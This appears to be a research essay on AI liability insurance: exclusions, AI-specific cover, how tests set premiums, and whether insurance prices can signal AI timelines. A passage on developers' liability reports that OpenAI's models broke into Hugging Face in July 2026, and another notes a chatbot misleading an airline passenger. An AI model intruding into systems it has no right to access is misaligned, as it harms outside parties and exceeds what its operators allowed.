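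Two published reviews of AI insurance appear to contradict each other. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, adapted a grid by the broker Aon that sets 14 AI risks against eight kinds of corporate insurance. The adapted grid marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded, 13 as available and nine as limited. Leung and colleagues set 55 threats against 26 products and exclusions and found a public position in 461 combinations, of which 243 were advertised cover, 127 were silent and 91 were exclusions.

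The Geneva grid overstates insurers' retreat, because many of its exclusions have nothing to do with AI. For example, a policy against employment lawsuits never covered patent disputes. Leung and colleagues probably overstate how much is covered, as they acknowledge, because they counted a threat as covered if the seller's public materials named it. Their map also gives a product with hardly any customers the same weight as one that thousands of businesses buy.

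### Broader wordings and the brokers' objection

Some insurers wrote exclusions that go further than ISO's. W. R. Berkley's excludes "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI by anyone, as quoted in Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. It applies to every kind of AI, including older kinds that filter spam and detect fraud. Because it includes alleged use, a policyholder could lose its cover when a claimant wrongly blames AI. Leung and colleagues judged that one of Berkley's forms excludes 39 of their 55 threats.

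The drafting was sometimes careless. Reuters (2025) reported that Frederick Mutual defined AI as "anything that uses artificial intelligence", and that Philadelphia Insurance, in a filing it later withdrew, defined generative AI as the content that generative AI tools produce. The few rejections by state regulators were partly for wording that was too broad or did not define generative AI.

Exclusions for architects and engineers had a clearer basis. They cite research in which legal and general-purpose AI models gave false information between 20% and 88% of the time, depending on the tool and the test. These rates come from older models answering legal questions, so they are a poor guide to how often an engineer's AI-assisted drawing will be wrong in 2026.

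Brokers, who arrange insurance for businesses, object to the broad wordings. John Doyle, the chief executive of Marsh, told analysts in October that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). His colleague Nick Studer said that one category of AI risk is an evolution of existing risks, and that in this category it will be impossible to separate AI from the other causes of a loss. If an accountant uses AI to check a tax return and misses an error, the client's claim is an ordinary negligence claim, but an AI exclusion would make the insurer and the accountant argue about how much the software contributed.

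The objection is sound, although brokers also have a commercial reason to make it, since they have less to sell when insurers remove cover. Lam defends exclusions by arguing that an underwriter who cannot exclude one risk may refuse to insure the customer at all. That is plausible for a company that builds AI systems, but much less so for a plumber who uses a chatbot to write invoices. For the same reason, insurers that compete for ordinary customers may hesitate to exclude AI. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes, told Jergler that some insurers may prefer to cover AI and charge more.

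### Policies that pay for AI failures

Companies that sell AI cover differ in what must happen before they pay. The table illustrates these differences with five products, using details from CSIS and from Leung and colleagues.

| Product | On sale since | What leads to payment | Highest limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re aiSure | 2018 | A model performs worse than an agreed level | no figure |
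| AXA XL endorsement | October 2024 | Poisoned training data, infringement of usage rights or breach of the EU AI Act | no figure |
| Armilla | April 2025 | Errors, invented answers, poor performance or breach of regulations | $25 million |
| AIUC | July 2025 | Failure of an AI agent | $50 million |
| Testudo | January 2026 | A claim against the customer over its generative AI | no figure |

AXA XL's endorsement, an addition to its cyber policy, covers companies that develop or run their own generative models, but not those that use a service such as ChatGPT, as most businesses do. CFC, a British specialist insurer, added explicit AI cover to seven of its existing products in June 2026. Munich Re's subsidiary HSB launched AI liability cover for small businesses in March. In Risk & Insurance's *AI Risk Is Here*, Munich Re and HSB define AI as any statistical model that produces an output or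 acts autonomously. This definition is nearly as broad as Berkley's, but it is used to add cover instead of removing it.

Armilla, AIUC and Testudo design and sell insurance policies, while other companies provide the money for claims. For Armilla, these include the Lloyd's syndicate Chaucer and the insurer Axis. These three firms, which are the most vocal about the dangers of AI, therefore earn income from selling cover without bearing most of the losses.

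Sellers advertise limits but rarely premiums, and they have published no claims data that would let an outsider calculate a loss ratio. The closest evidence on prices is a Geneva Association survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries. More than 90% said they needed cover for AI, and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for explicit cover of generative AI. These answers measure stated willingness to pay, and surveys of telematics insurance showed that far more people approve of it than buy it.

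Many customers that lose cover will struggle to replace it. When ISO removed cyber risk from ordinary liability policies, businesses could buy separate cyber insurance. Trades Coverage found no standard product that replaces the AI cover contractors are losing, although its search did not include insurers that operate outside the normal filing system. The Chinese government, by contrast, is encouraging insurers to cover AI. Its guidelines of March 2026 named AI as a priority for specialised insurance, and the state-controlled insurer PICC has sold trial cover for copyright and reputation claims over AI-generated content.

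### How a test becomes a price

An insurer has no claims history for a new AI model, but it can test the model, sometimes thousands of times in a day. Munich Re uses such tests to price its aiSure policies. A company that sells an AI tool guarantees its customers a certain level of performance. Munich Re examines the model and agrees with the company on a performance measure and a threshold. If the tool falls below the threshold, the policy reimburses the company for what it owes under the guarantee.

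Suppose, with invented figures, that a tool checks 100,000 mortgage documents a year and its maker guarantees an error rate of no more than 2%. The insurer will pay $50 for every error above that. It tests the tool on 10,000 documents that are new to the tool and finds 150 errors, or 1.5%. If the true rate were 2%, fewer than one such test in a thousand would find so few errors, so the insurer can be confident that the tool currently meets the guarantee. Three errors in a test of 200 documents would also be 1.5%, but a tool with a true rate of 2.5% would do at least that well about a quarter of the time.

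The large test does not show how the tool will perform next year. Lenders may introduce new forms, or applicants may change how they fill them in, and a model trained on old documents will then make more mistakes. This is called drift. If the insurer thinks there is a 10% chance that the error rate will rise to 4% for the year, the expected cost is:

10% × 2,000 errors above the guarantee × $50 = $10,000

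The insurer then adds expenses and a charge for uncertainty to the expected cost. If it thinks the chance of drift is 20%, the expected cost doubles, although the test result is the same. Testing makes up for the missing claims history of the current model, but judgement still determines most of the price.

Liability cover for a chatbot is harder to price, because an error costs the insurer nothing unless somebody suffers harm and claims for it:

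Claims cost = answers × error rate × share of errors that lead to a claim × average claim

If an AI system gives 10 million answers with an error rate of 1%, one error in 10,000 leads to a claim, and claims average $50,000, the total cost is $500,000. If one error in 1,000 leads to a claim, the cost is $5 million. A test can measure the error rate precisely, but only claims experience can show how often errors lead to claims and how large the average claim is.

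Insurers also use checks that fall short of testing. AIUC requires customers to pass an audit against its own standard, and Beazley's underwriters ask structured questions about how a customer supervises its AI. The most capable models are becoming harder to test. In a June 2026 analysis cited by CSIS, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re found that developers restrict access to some models and that public benchmarks no longer separate the best ones. Gallagher Re concluded that insurers have to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

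### What AI developers have been able to buy

The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through Aon. That is six times AIUC's highest limit, but less than the $500 million that American insurers offer for a single nuclear site. Kevin Kalinich, who leads Aon's work on intangible assets, said the industry did not yet have enough capacity to cover the developers of the leading models. CSIS puts the highest publicly visible limits in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

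Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, five times OpenAI's reported insurance cover, to settle authors' copyright claims, and paid from its own funds. The comparison understates the size of the insurance market, because the settlement concerned pirated books and liability insurers commonly refuse to pay for deliberate acts. A larger policy might therefore not have helped. The settlement still shows that a single dispute can cost a developer far more than insurers have been willing to cover.

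Both companies have reportedly considered setting up captives, the in-house insurers that large vehicle fleets also use. A captive helps its owner set money aside and buy reinsurance, but the owner still bears the losses. The developers also limit their liability by contract. OpenAI's standard business terms cap what it owes a customer at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months, so a firm that paid $60,000 in that period and lost $5 million would recover at most $60,000. The main exception is copyright and similar claims, against which OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google promise to protect their customers.

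Contracts cannot limit claims by outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and had no contract with OpenAI. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to strengthen the defences of the wider AI community, and OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS published its report. That amount is a third of the insurance cover OpenAI was reported to have, though the request is not a lawsuit.

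### Why insurers exclude AI

Insurers might exclude AI because they expect heavy losses, because they cannot estimate the losses, or because one faulty model could bring thousands of claims at once.

The evidence that insurers expect heavy losses comes mostly from lawsuits. The total number of American lawsuits over generative AI rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to Testudo. Wolfe Research counted about 800 consumer lawsuits over AI against American businesses in 2025, up 140% in a year. AIG said in its filing that claims would probably increase, and Allianz expects losses to rise substantially, according to its *AI Risk*. But the increase in lawsuits started from almost nothing, and 800 is a small number for an industry that insures millions of businesses. Allianz also says that on current claims alone, AI would not rank among the most significant causes of loss, and Doyle described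 claims so far as "very limited".

Allianz cautions that insurers may be paying for AI losses without recording them as such, because an investigator often cannot prove that a criminal used AI to write a convincing email. Some of the claims Allianz can identify are against company directors who exaggerated what their AI could do. Those losses come from misleading investors and would happen even if the AI never made a mistake.

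The case for unknown losses is stronger, because insurers and their advisers admit to the problem. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in its market in mid-2025 and found that most answers rested on "views and opinions rather than data". Insurers often did not know whether a customer used AI. In February 2026 the reinsurance broker Lockton Re wrote that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks". Testudo's chief executive, whose company stands to gain sales from this view, told S&P Global that underwriters were paying claims on a risk they did not really understand.

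The Geneva Association reached a similar conclusion when it tested generative AI against nine standard conditions for insurability. AI failed three outright, one of them because customers know much more about their AI than insurers can. CSIS adds that the size of losses is unpredictable, ranging from the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada had to pay after its chatbot misled a passenger to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. This range exaggerates the difficulty because it combines different kinds of loss. It also includes a $25 million theft in which criminals impersonated executives on video calls, and the $110 million that a solar company is demanding from Google for false statements in its AI summaries. An insurer would price theft, libel and copyright separately, and each has a long claims history without AI.

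Insurers' fear of many simultaneous claims is clearest in their comments about AI developers. Kalinich told the Financial Times that insurers could not afford an error by an AI provider that turned into 1,000 or 10,000 losses, which he called a "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". Gallagher, another broker, points out that businesses depend on a small number of model providers. AIUC's report describes a scenario in which a severe event causes about $100 billion of direct losses, but gives no probability for it. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers losses that accumulate in this way across many insurers' customers.

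A nuclear accident also threatened losses larger than insurers could cover, but insurers knew where every reactor was. CSIS argues that the government guarantee for reactors is hard to copy for AI because thousands of unrelated businesses in different industries may use the same model. An insurer often does not know how many of its customers use a particular model, so it cannot limit their number, as cyber insurers do for customers who rely on the same cloud provider.

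The standard forms treat careful and reckless companies alike, which suggests, as it did for nuclear power, that frequent losses are not insurers' main worry. Insurers worried only about simultaneous claims could cap what they pay for any one model's failure and keep covering isolated mistakes, but the ISO forms exclude even a single libel or injury claim when no other customer has the same problem. The exclusions are broad, and many insurers have permission to use them but have not done so. This suggests that insurers mainly do not know what AI will cost them and want to be able to stop covering it quickly.

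Two pieces of evidence point more towards fear of very large losses than towards uncertainty about the average claim. First, about 40% of the generative AI exclusion filings that Insuraviews studied were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay only after a customer's ordinary cover runs out. Second, insurers offer developers low limits, whereas an insurer that was merely unsure of the average claim could sell more cover at a higher price. AXA XL's refusal to cover users of outside AI services fits both explanations. Those customers share a few models, so their claims could arrive together, and AXA XL cannot inspect a model its customer did not build.

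## What insurance prices and reserves can show about AI timelines

Insurers' exclusions and low limits suggest that they do not know what AI will cost them. Their prices might still contain some information about AI timelines, meaning forecasts of when AI systems will reach a given level of ability and when businesses will rely on them. An insurer that expects AI agents to do most office work by 2030 should expect different claims from one that doesn't, but it is difficult to infer an insurer's expectations from its prices.

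### One premium and seven unknowns

AIUC, the firm that certifies and insures AI agents, has published a formula for pricing them. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, write it as

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Exposure is the amount of AI use, probability is the chance that one use causes a loss, and severity is the average cost of that loss. The next three terms adjust for the system's design and safeguards, the customer's industry, and the chance that one fault affects many customers at once.

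Suppose, with invented figures, that the system, sector and accumulation adjustments are 0.8, 1.25 and 1.2, and that the profit margin is 20%. Over the next year the customer triples its use of an AI agent, and the agent's failure rate halves:

| | This year | Next year |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Chance of a loss per task | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Average loss | $5,000 | $5,000 |
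| Expected losses | $50,000 | $75,000 |
| Premium | $75,000 | $112,500 |

The premium rises by 50% although the agent has become twice as reliable. The price per task falls from 75 cents to 37.5 cents, but an outsider who knows the total premium and none of the seven other quantities might conclude that AI is becoming more dangerous.

AIUC's data suggest that use and reliability have already moved in this way. From 2023 to 2025, its index of incidents involving the leading AI models grew about 100% a year, and its index of usage grew about 350% a year. Over those two years, incidents quadrupled and usage grew about 20-fold, so incidents per use fell by roughly 80%. Expected losses would still have quadrupled if the average loss had stayed the same. Trout and colleagues warn that the data are too noisy and cover too short a period for strong conclusions, and that part of the fall in incidents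 per use probably comes from people learning where AI works well. They also think the worst incidents are becoming more expensive.

Real premiums contain less information than the formula implies, because insurers seldom measure AI use and usually rely on a customer's revenue or headcount instead. If the customer in the example had the same revenue in both years, an insurer that priced on revenue would charge it the same premium in both, whatever its AI use. The formula also omits expenses, which take about a quarter of the premium in cyber insurance.

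### What else moves a price

Courts and legislators can change premiums even when the technology stays the same. Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that holding businesses strictly liable for AI injuries would considerably raise insurance costs, partly because liability insurers would pay for injuries that victims' health insurance already covers. The Institute for Law & AI, in its comments on Californian AI policy, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), argues that insurance probably won't work without liability. A company that nobody can sue has little reason to buy liability cover, however dangerous its product.

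Competition can also push a price below the expected cost when insurers accept losses to win customers. Cyber insurance prices kept falling in 2025 while claims rose. Prices also depend on customers' precautions. According to Trout and colleagues, cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for strong security, and nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineering reports. A fall in the average AI premium might therefore mean that customers had bought better safeguards for the same models.

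The cost of capital may matter most for rare, large losses. Suppose a risk has a 1% chance of costing an insurer $100 million in a year, an expected loss of $1 million. To be sure of paying, the insurer needs $100 million available. If investors want 6% a year for putting that money at risk, the premium has to be about $7 million. If they accepted 3%, it would be about $4 million. The price would fall by more than 40% even though estimates of the risk hadn't changed.

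### Four conditions for a usable signal

A price or reserve is useful evidence about AI timelines only if it meets four conditions:

- The contract runs long enough to reach the years in question.
- The loss depends on what AI systems can do.
- The contract covers that loss.
- Insurers sell enough of these contracts for the price to reflect more than one company's guess.

The table applies them to five kinds of contract or reserve.

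| | Long enough | Depends on AI capability | Covers the loss | Enough sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual liability policy | No | Partly | Often unclear | Yes for ordinary policies, no for AI policies |
| Reserve for old liability claims | No, past events only | Only on systems already used | Depends on old wording | Yes |
| 30-year life policy | Yes | Weakly | Yes | Yes |
| Annuity | Yes | Weakly | Yes | Yes |
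| Catastrophe bond for AI | Probably a few years | If designed to | If designed to | No market yet |

AI is likely to change more than cars do during a one-year liability policy. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an AI agent can complete without human help is doubling about every four months. If that continues, it will multiply by eight over the year, so an underwriter cannot assume that the customer's agent will stay as it is. But the underwriter can change the price at renewal, so two insurers with the same view of 2027 should charge the same premium for that year, even if one expects AI to surpass human experts in 2029 and the other expects that it never will.

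Reserves can stay open for decades, as they did for asbestos, but they pay for events that have already happened. If insurers in 2040 add billions to their reserves for AI injuries from 2026, the increase will reflect the AI systems of 2026 and the courts of the 2030s. Some reserves do depend on future technology. An insurer that owes lifelong care to an injured worker has to estimate medical costs and the worker's lifespan, and AI could change both. However, insurers publish reserves by line of business and year, without a separate figure for such assumptions.

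### Long bets on human lifespans

Life insurance comes closest to a thirty-year forecast that insurers have staked money on. Insurers generally can't raise the price of a fixed-premium policy after selling it, and some policies last much longer than thirty years. Insurance Thought Leadership's *AI Can Help Fill Key Gap for Life Insurers* describes a policy issued in 1928 and still in force in 2012. Annuities, which pay an income until the customer dies, cover similarly long periods. AI could affect both by speeding up medical research and diagnosis, or by causing deaths.

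Actuaries allow for medical progress through an annual rate of improvement, the percentage by which death rates fall each year. LIMRA's *The Pricing Challenge of Longer Lives*, a 2026 presentation on life insurance pricing, puts the current assumption at about 1.3%. If an insurer expected AI to add one percentage point, the death rates it forecasts would be about 10% lower after ten years and 26% lower after thirty. But a rise in the interest rate from 4% to 5% cuts today's cost of a payment due in thirty years by 25%, so a fall in the price of life cover could come from either higher interest rates or expected progress from AI.

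Comparing the prices of life policies and annuities helps to separate the effect of interest rates from that of expected medical progress. Higher interest rates make both products cheaper. Faster medical progress makes annuities more expensive but life policies cheaper, because customers pay premiums for longer and die later. If life policies became cheaper while annuities became more expensive, interest rates would be an unlikely explanation. An insurer that expected AI to cause a deadly catastrophe would raise the price of life policies and lower that of annuities, and one that gave equal weight to catastrophe and medical progress might change neither. Even a clear change in prices would not identify AI as the cause, since better obesity drugs would have the same effect as faster medical progress from AI.

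### Have actuaries put AI into their long-run assumptions?

No major life insurer or actuarial body appears to have published a central forecast with a separate allowance for AI. British pension schemes and insurers commonly use a model from the Continuous Mortality Investigation, an actuarial research body. According to the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries' *CMI Model shows further rise in cohort life expectancy* (2026), the latest version kept the previous year's method and added newer death data. It raised life expectancy at 65 by about eight weeks for men and six for women, because mortality was low in 2025.

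Users of the model must choose their own long-term rate of improvement, and the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries uses 1.5% a year as an illustration. An insurer that expected AI to transform medicine could enter a higher rate. But the rate combines every cause of longer life, so an outsider who saw a higher rate would not know whether AI was the reason.

Insurers' and reinsurers' longevity assumptions fell by about 3% between 2019 and 2024 and held steady at the end of 2025, according to a survey in the consultancy LCP's *Are life expectancies bouncing back?* (2026). LCP attributes much of the fall to the pandemic and would not be surprised if the assumptions rose next. It names obesity drugs and earlier cancer detection as possible reasons for longer lives. LCP's *Longevity Report 2026* (2026) describes AI's first effects on health care as administrative, such as less time spent booking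 appointments.

British official projections have also become more cautious. *Calibrating tomorrow* (2026), from the Government Actuary's Department, explains that the national statistics office cut its long-term rate of mortality improvement, which applies at most ages from 2047, from 1.2% to 1.1% a year. The paper lists AI-enabled diagnostics among several innovations that could change life expectancy, but does not quantify their effects. Forecasters of British life expectancy underestimated gains from the 1980s to the 2000s, when treatment of heart disease improved quickly, and overestimated them after progress slowed in about 2011. In both periods they relied too heavily on the recent trend.

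Some actuaries have asked whether AI makes that reliance riskier. In its call for papers for *The Potential Impact of AI on Human Longevity* (2025), the Society of Actuaries asked whether current mortality assumptions should account for AI. None of the nine essays in the collection represents the society's position. Dave (2025), in *How Might the Use of AI to Improve Life Expectancy*, argues that methods based on past deaths cannot capture a change with no precedent. Dave recommends forecasting each influence on mortality separately, with one scenario in which AI remains a tool and another in which general AI arrives quickly. Tan (2025), in *Implications of AI Advancement on Human Lifespan*, sees no clearly observable gain in longevity from AI yet. Tan, a valuation actuary at Swiss Re, warns that insurers will reserve too little for life policies if they overestimate progress, and too little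 for annuities if they underestimate it.

*AI as a Principal Driver of Mortality Improvement* (Woo, 2025) has the most definite forecast of the essays. Woo, who works on risk models at Moody's, expects AI to halve the time it takes to develop drugs, and thinks American life expectancy might rise by five years between 2030 and 2055, compared with 3.3 years between 1990 and 2015. However, no insurance policy depends on this forecast, and nobody can check it fully until 2055.

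Insurers could be ignoring AI or counting on it without naming it. LIMRA compares the assumed mortality improvement of 1.3% a year with estimates of how much the new obesity drugs will contribute, which are 0.1% to 0.3% from Swiss Re and 0.2% to 0.5% from Munich Re. Most of the assumed improvement must therefore come from something else, and AI-designed drugs may be part of it. An actuary could leave the rate unchanged because they expect AI to have no effect, or because they expect it to continue the kind of improvement that antibiotics and heart drugs brought. An actuary who confidently expects AI to speed up medicine dramatically in the next decade would be unlikely to leave the rate unchanged, unless they also expect AI to cause many deaths.

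*The future of life expectancy* (2023), from the reinsurer Swiss Re's research institute, listed AI among its emerging topics, alongside climate change and pandemics, and forecast that the largest gains would come from cancer diagnosis and treatment. In a Standard Life survey reported in Actuarial Post's *Health innovations may trigger longevity challenge*, 88% of pension trustees had not yet decided how new health innovations could affect what their schemes owe.

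### Catastrophe bonds for AI

Catastrophe bonds could also let investors bet on AI disasters directly. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) suggests that a large AI incident may prompt a market in such bonds, like the one that already exists for cyber risk. Suppose a bond paid 6 percentage points a year more than a safe investment. A buyer who wanted no reward for taking risk would accept that if the yearly chance of losing everything were about 6%. Investors in catastrophe bonds generally want to earn more than the expected loss, so their own estimate would probably be lower, and the extra yield is better treated as a rough upper limit on the probability.

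A series of bonds maturing in 2028, 2030 and 2032 could show when investors expected the danger to grow. This would be the closest thing to a published AI timeline from people with money at stake. Trout and colleagues doubt that it would work well because the product is complicated, AI companies know much more than investors, and someone has to pay for a costly risk assessment before anyone will buy. The bonds would also track only harm, so if AI became extremely capable without causing disasters, they would pay in full and their yields would look much as they would if AI had stalled.

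### Losses that leave no trace in the price

An insurer charges for what it might have to pay, which can be far less than the harm its customer might cause. The table uses invented probabilities for one AI company whose policy has a $10 million limit.

| Yearly chance | Harm | Expected harm | Expected payment by the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1 million | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 1% | $50 million | $500,000 | $100,000 |
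| 0.01% | $100 billion | $10,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Total | | $10,600,000 | $201,000 |

The premium, before expenses, covers about 2% of the expected harm. If the chance of the $100 billion disaster rose tenfold, expected harm would rise to about $101 million, but the insurer's expected payment would rise only to $210,000. An outsider would see the price rise by less than 5%, which a change in the insurer's margin could easily cause.

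Bankruptcy, like a policy limit, caps what an insurer can lose. If an insurer with $500 million of capital sells policies on which one faulty model could cause $5 billion of claims, its owners can lose only the $500 million, so they have no financial reason to charge for the other $4.5 billion. Regulators and reinsurers try to prevent this by making insurers hold more capital or sell less cover, which keeps the risk out of the market. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes below about $50 billion and virtually none above that.

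The company that causes the harm has a similar limit. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of a system that kills a million people, where the damages would exhaust any plausible insurance and bankrupt the company, so it has no financial reason to care whether the toll might be even higher. Trout adds that in an existential catastrophe even governments could not pay. Life insurance prices cannot include the risk of human extinction, because a policy that would pay out only when no insurer or heir survived would be worthless to its buyer. Low premiums are therefore no evidence that insurers consider extreme AI risks unlikely.

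### Can insurers assess AI risk?

Supporters of insurance accept many of these limits but think insurers could still become good judges of AI. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that markets are good at gathering information, trying different approaches and adjusting costs as they learn. Tomei and colleagues think actuarial scrutiny could restrain hype. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist compare AI with fire in eighteenth-century Philadelphia, where Benjamin Franklin's insurance rewarded safer buildings. Dattani and Kvist founded AIUC, so they have a financial interest in this view.

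Their best argument is that insurers do not have to wait for claims. An insurer can test a system's error rate, as Munich Re does, and can also hire experts to attack the system and find the worst it will do. Unlike claims tables, which average over older systems, these tests measure the customer's current one. A crude premium may also be better than none. If it rose with AI use, a company that now pays nothing for the risk it creates could compare that price with the cost of a safeguard.

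Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, reply that people once made the same argument about cyber insurance. In 2012 the American government gathered experts to discuss how to grow the market, hoping that insurers would collect claims data, identify the security measures that worked and reward customers for adopting them. Instead, most insurers came to set prices by revenue and industry and relied on questionnaires, which might record that a company used a second login step but miss old accounts without it. Proper testing is expensive, and insurers competing for customers have reason to skip it. Some insurers avoided collecting details of incidents in case plaintiffs obtained them. Their data also failed to predict the rise of ransomware. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be harder still, because the data become outdated faster and few companies know how to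 secure their own systems.

However, Tech Policy Press's *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with helping to make a second login step standard. Trout and colleagues cite a German survey in which cyber losses rose over four years by about 70% for insured businesses and by 250% across the economy. They also report that the best-performing quarter of large American cyber insurers had an average loss ratio of 29% from 2018 to 2024, and that the gap between the best and worst quarters of insurers widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020.

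These figures support the optimists less than they seem to. Sorting insurers by loss ratio always produces a gap, even if they differ only by luck, and a surge in large claims will widen it. A low loss ratio can also mean an insurer charged too much. German businesses that buy cyber insurance may have been more careful to begin with. Trout and colleagues call early nuclear pricing "remarkably accurate", which is hard to reconcile with decades of large refunds and with premiums that still look many times too high given the accident record.

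Most of this dispute is about whether insurance makes technology safer, but Schwarcz and Wolff's argument is even stronger on whether prices contain information. They accept that pricing by revenue and industry may keep insurers solvent. However, an insurer doesn't need a view on AI to set a premium based only on those two facts, so the premium cannot reveal one. They make an exception for narrow performance guarantees, such as Munich Re's, where the insurer does examine the system. Those prices contain information about one tool's error rate over the life of one contract, and they are mostly private.

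### Capability, deployment and harm

A forecaster might want to know what AI can do, how widely people use it, or how much damage it causes. Insurance data are much more informative about some of these questions than others.

| Question | Useful data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| What can AI do? | Insurers' test results, AI companies' risk disclosures | Results are mostly private, and companies choose what to emphasise |
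| How widely do people use it? | Insured miles, metered AI use, rate filings | Few insurers meter AI use, and an insurer may never apply what it files |
| How much harm does it cause? | Claims counts and payments, incident reports | Claims arrive late and seldom record whether AI was involved |

Insurers have little to add to what AI researchers know about capability. Trout and colleagues describe AI's progress using published measurements of what agents can do, so information currently flows from AI research to insurance. Company disclosures may be more useful to both fields. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes a Californian law of September 2025 that requires large AI companies to report their technology's risks and their safeguards. Tomei and colleagues want standard disclosures on topics such as computing power and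 adversarial testing, which would let outsiders compare companies. Trout and colleagues suggest that governments could give insurers summary scores from classified tests of the most capable models, such as a score for how much a model helps someone build a weapon.

Insurance data could be most valuable for tracking deployment. An insurer that charges by the automated mile has to count those miles, and the count shows how much driving people have handed over, whatever the price. Trout and colleagues propose metering AI agents in the same way. Model providers already record how often each customer uses their models and what actions its agents take, and could share those records with insurers as telematics devices share driving data. AIUC's partners report that usage changes sharply when a company moves from a trial to everyday operation. A yearly total of metered use across thousands of insured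 businesses would show how fast companies are making that move, provided customers agreed to share the data. Experience with telematics suggests that many will refuse unless the discount is large.

Rate filings are public and dated, so they show when an insurer first thought a technology justified a discount or an exclusion. They are weaker evidence of how much people use the technology.

Claims counts are the natural measure of harm, but they need to be compared with a measure of use, as the tripled workload showed. Trout and colleagues recommend that American regulators and Lloyd's collect the number of AI policies, their premiums and their loss ratios, and that insurers pool their incident records. Competition law already allows insurers to pool loss data, though they do not always do so. Anaesthetists and their insurers similarly began pooling closed malpractice claims. Deaths under anaesthesia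 fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and the pooled data probably helped. Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to require reports of AI harms, since companies have little reason to volunteer them. The American government did not pass a reporting law for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure until 2022, a decade after it had asked how to help the cyber insurance market.

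### Contracts and surveys that would look further ahead

Longer contracts would reveal more about AI timelines than better data on annual ones. Suppose an insurer offered a business one year of AI cover for $100,000, or three years for a fixed total of $360,000. If the first year costs the same in both, the insurer is charging an average of $130,000 for each of the next two. Today's court rulings and competition affect both offers, so comparing them removes much of what makes a single premium hard to interpret. The extra $30,000 would still include a charge for uncertainty and for expected changes in the law. Insurers would also resist fixing the price without the right to change it if the customer used more AI, and every such clause would remove part of the forecast from the price.

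Trout's 2025 article recommends a single specialised insurer for catastrophic AI risks, preferably a mutual owned by its customers, through which the leading AI companies would insure one another. These companies would know more about AI progress than any outside underwriter and would lose money if they misjudged it, so the mutual's prices could be an unusually good signal. But it would have only a handful of members, each with a reason to understate its own risks. Trout also thinks such an insurer is unlikely to form unless governments intervene.

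For risks that no insurer can cover, Trout proposed in 2024 that the government replace the market price with a paid survey. Developers would owe a fee for each large training run, based on experts' estimates of the chance of particular disasters within a set time. Respondents would earn more for answers that proved more common than respondents had predicted, which under certain assumptions makes honesty the best strategy. The government could exclude a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee. The survey would estimate the probability of a named event by a given date, which insurance prices don't provide. However, respondents' pay would depend on how their answers compared with other people's, not on whether the disaster happened.
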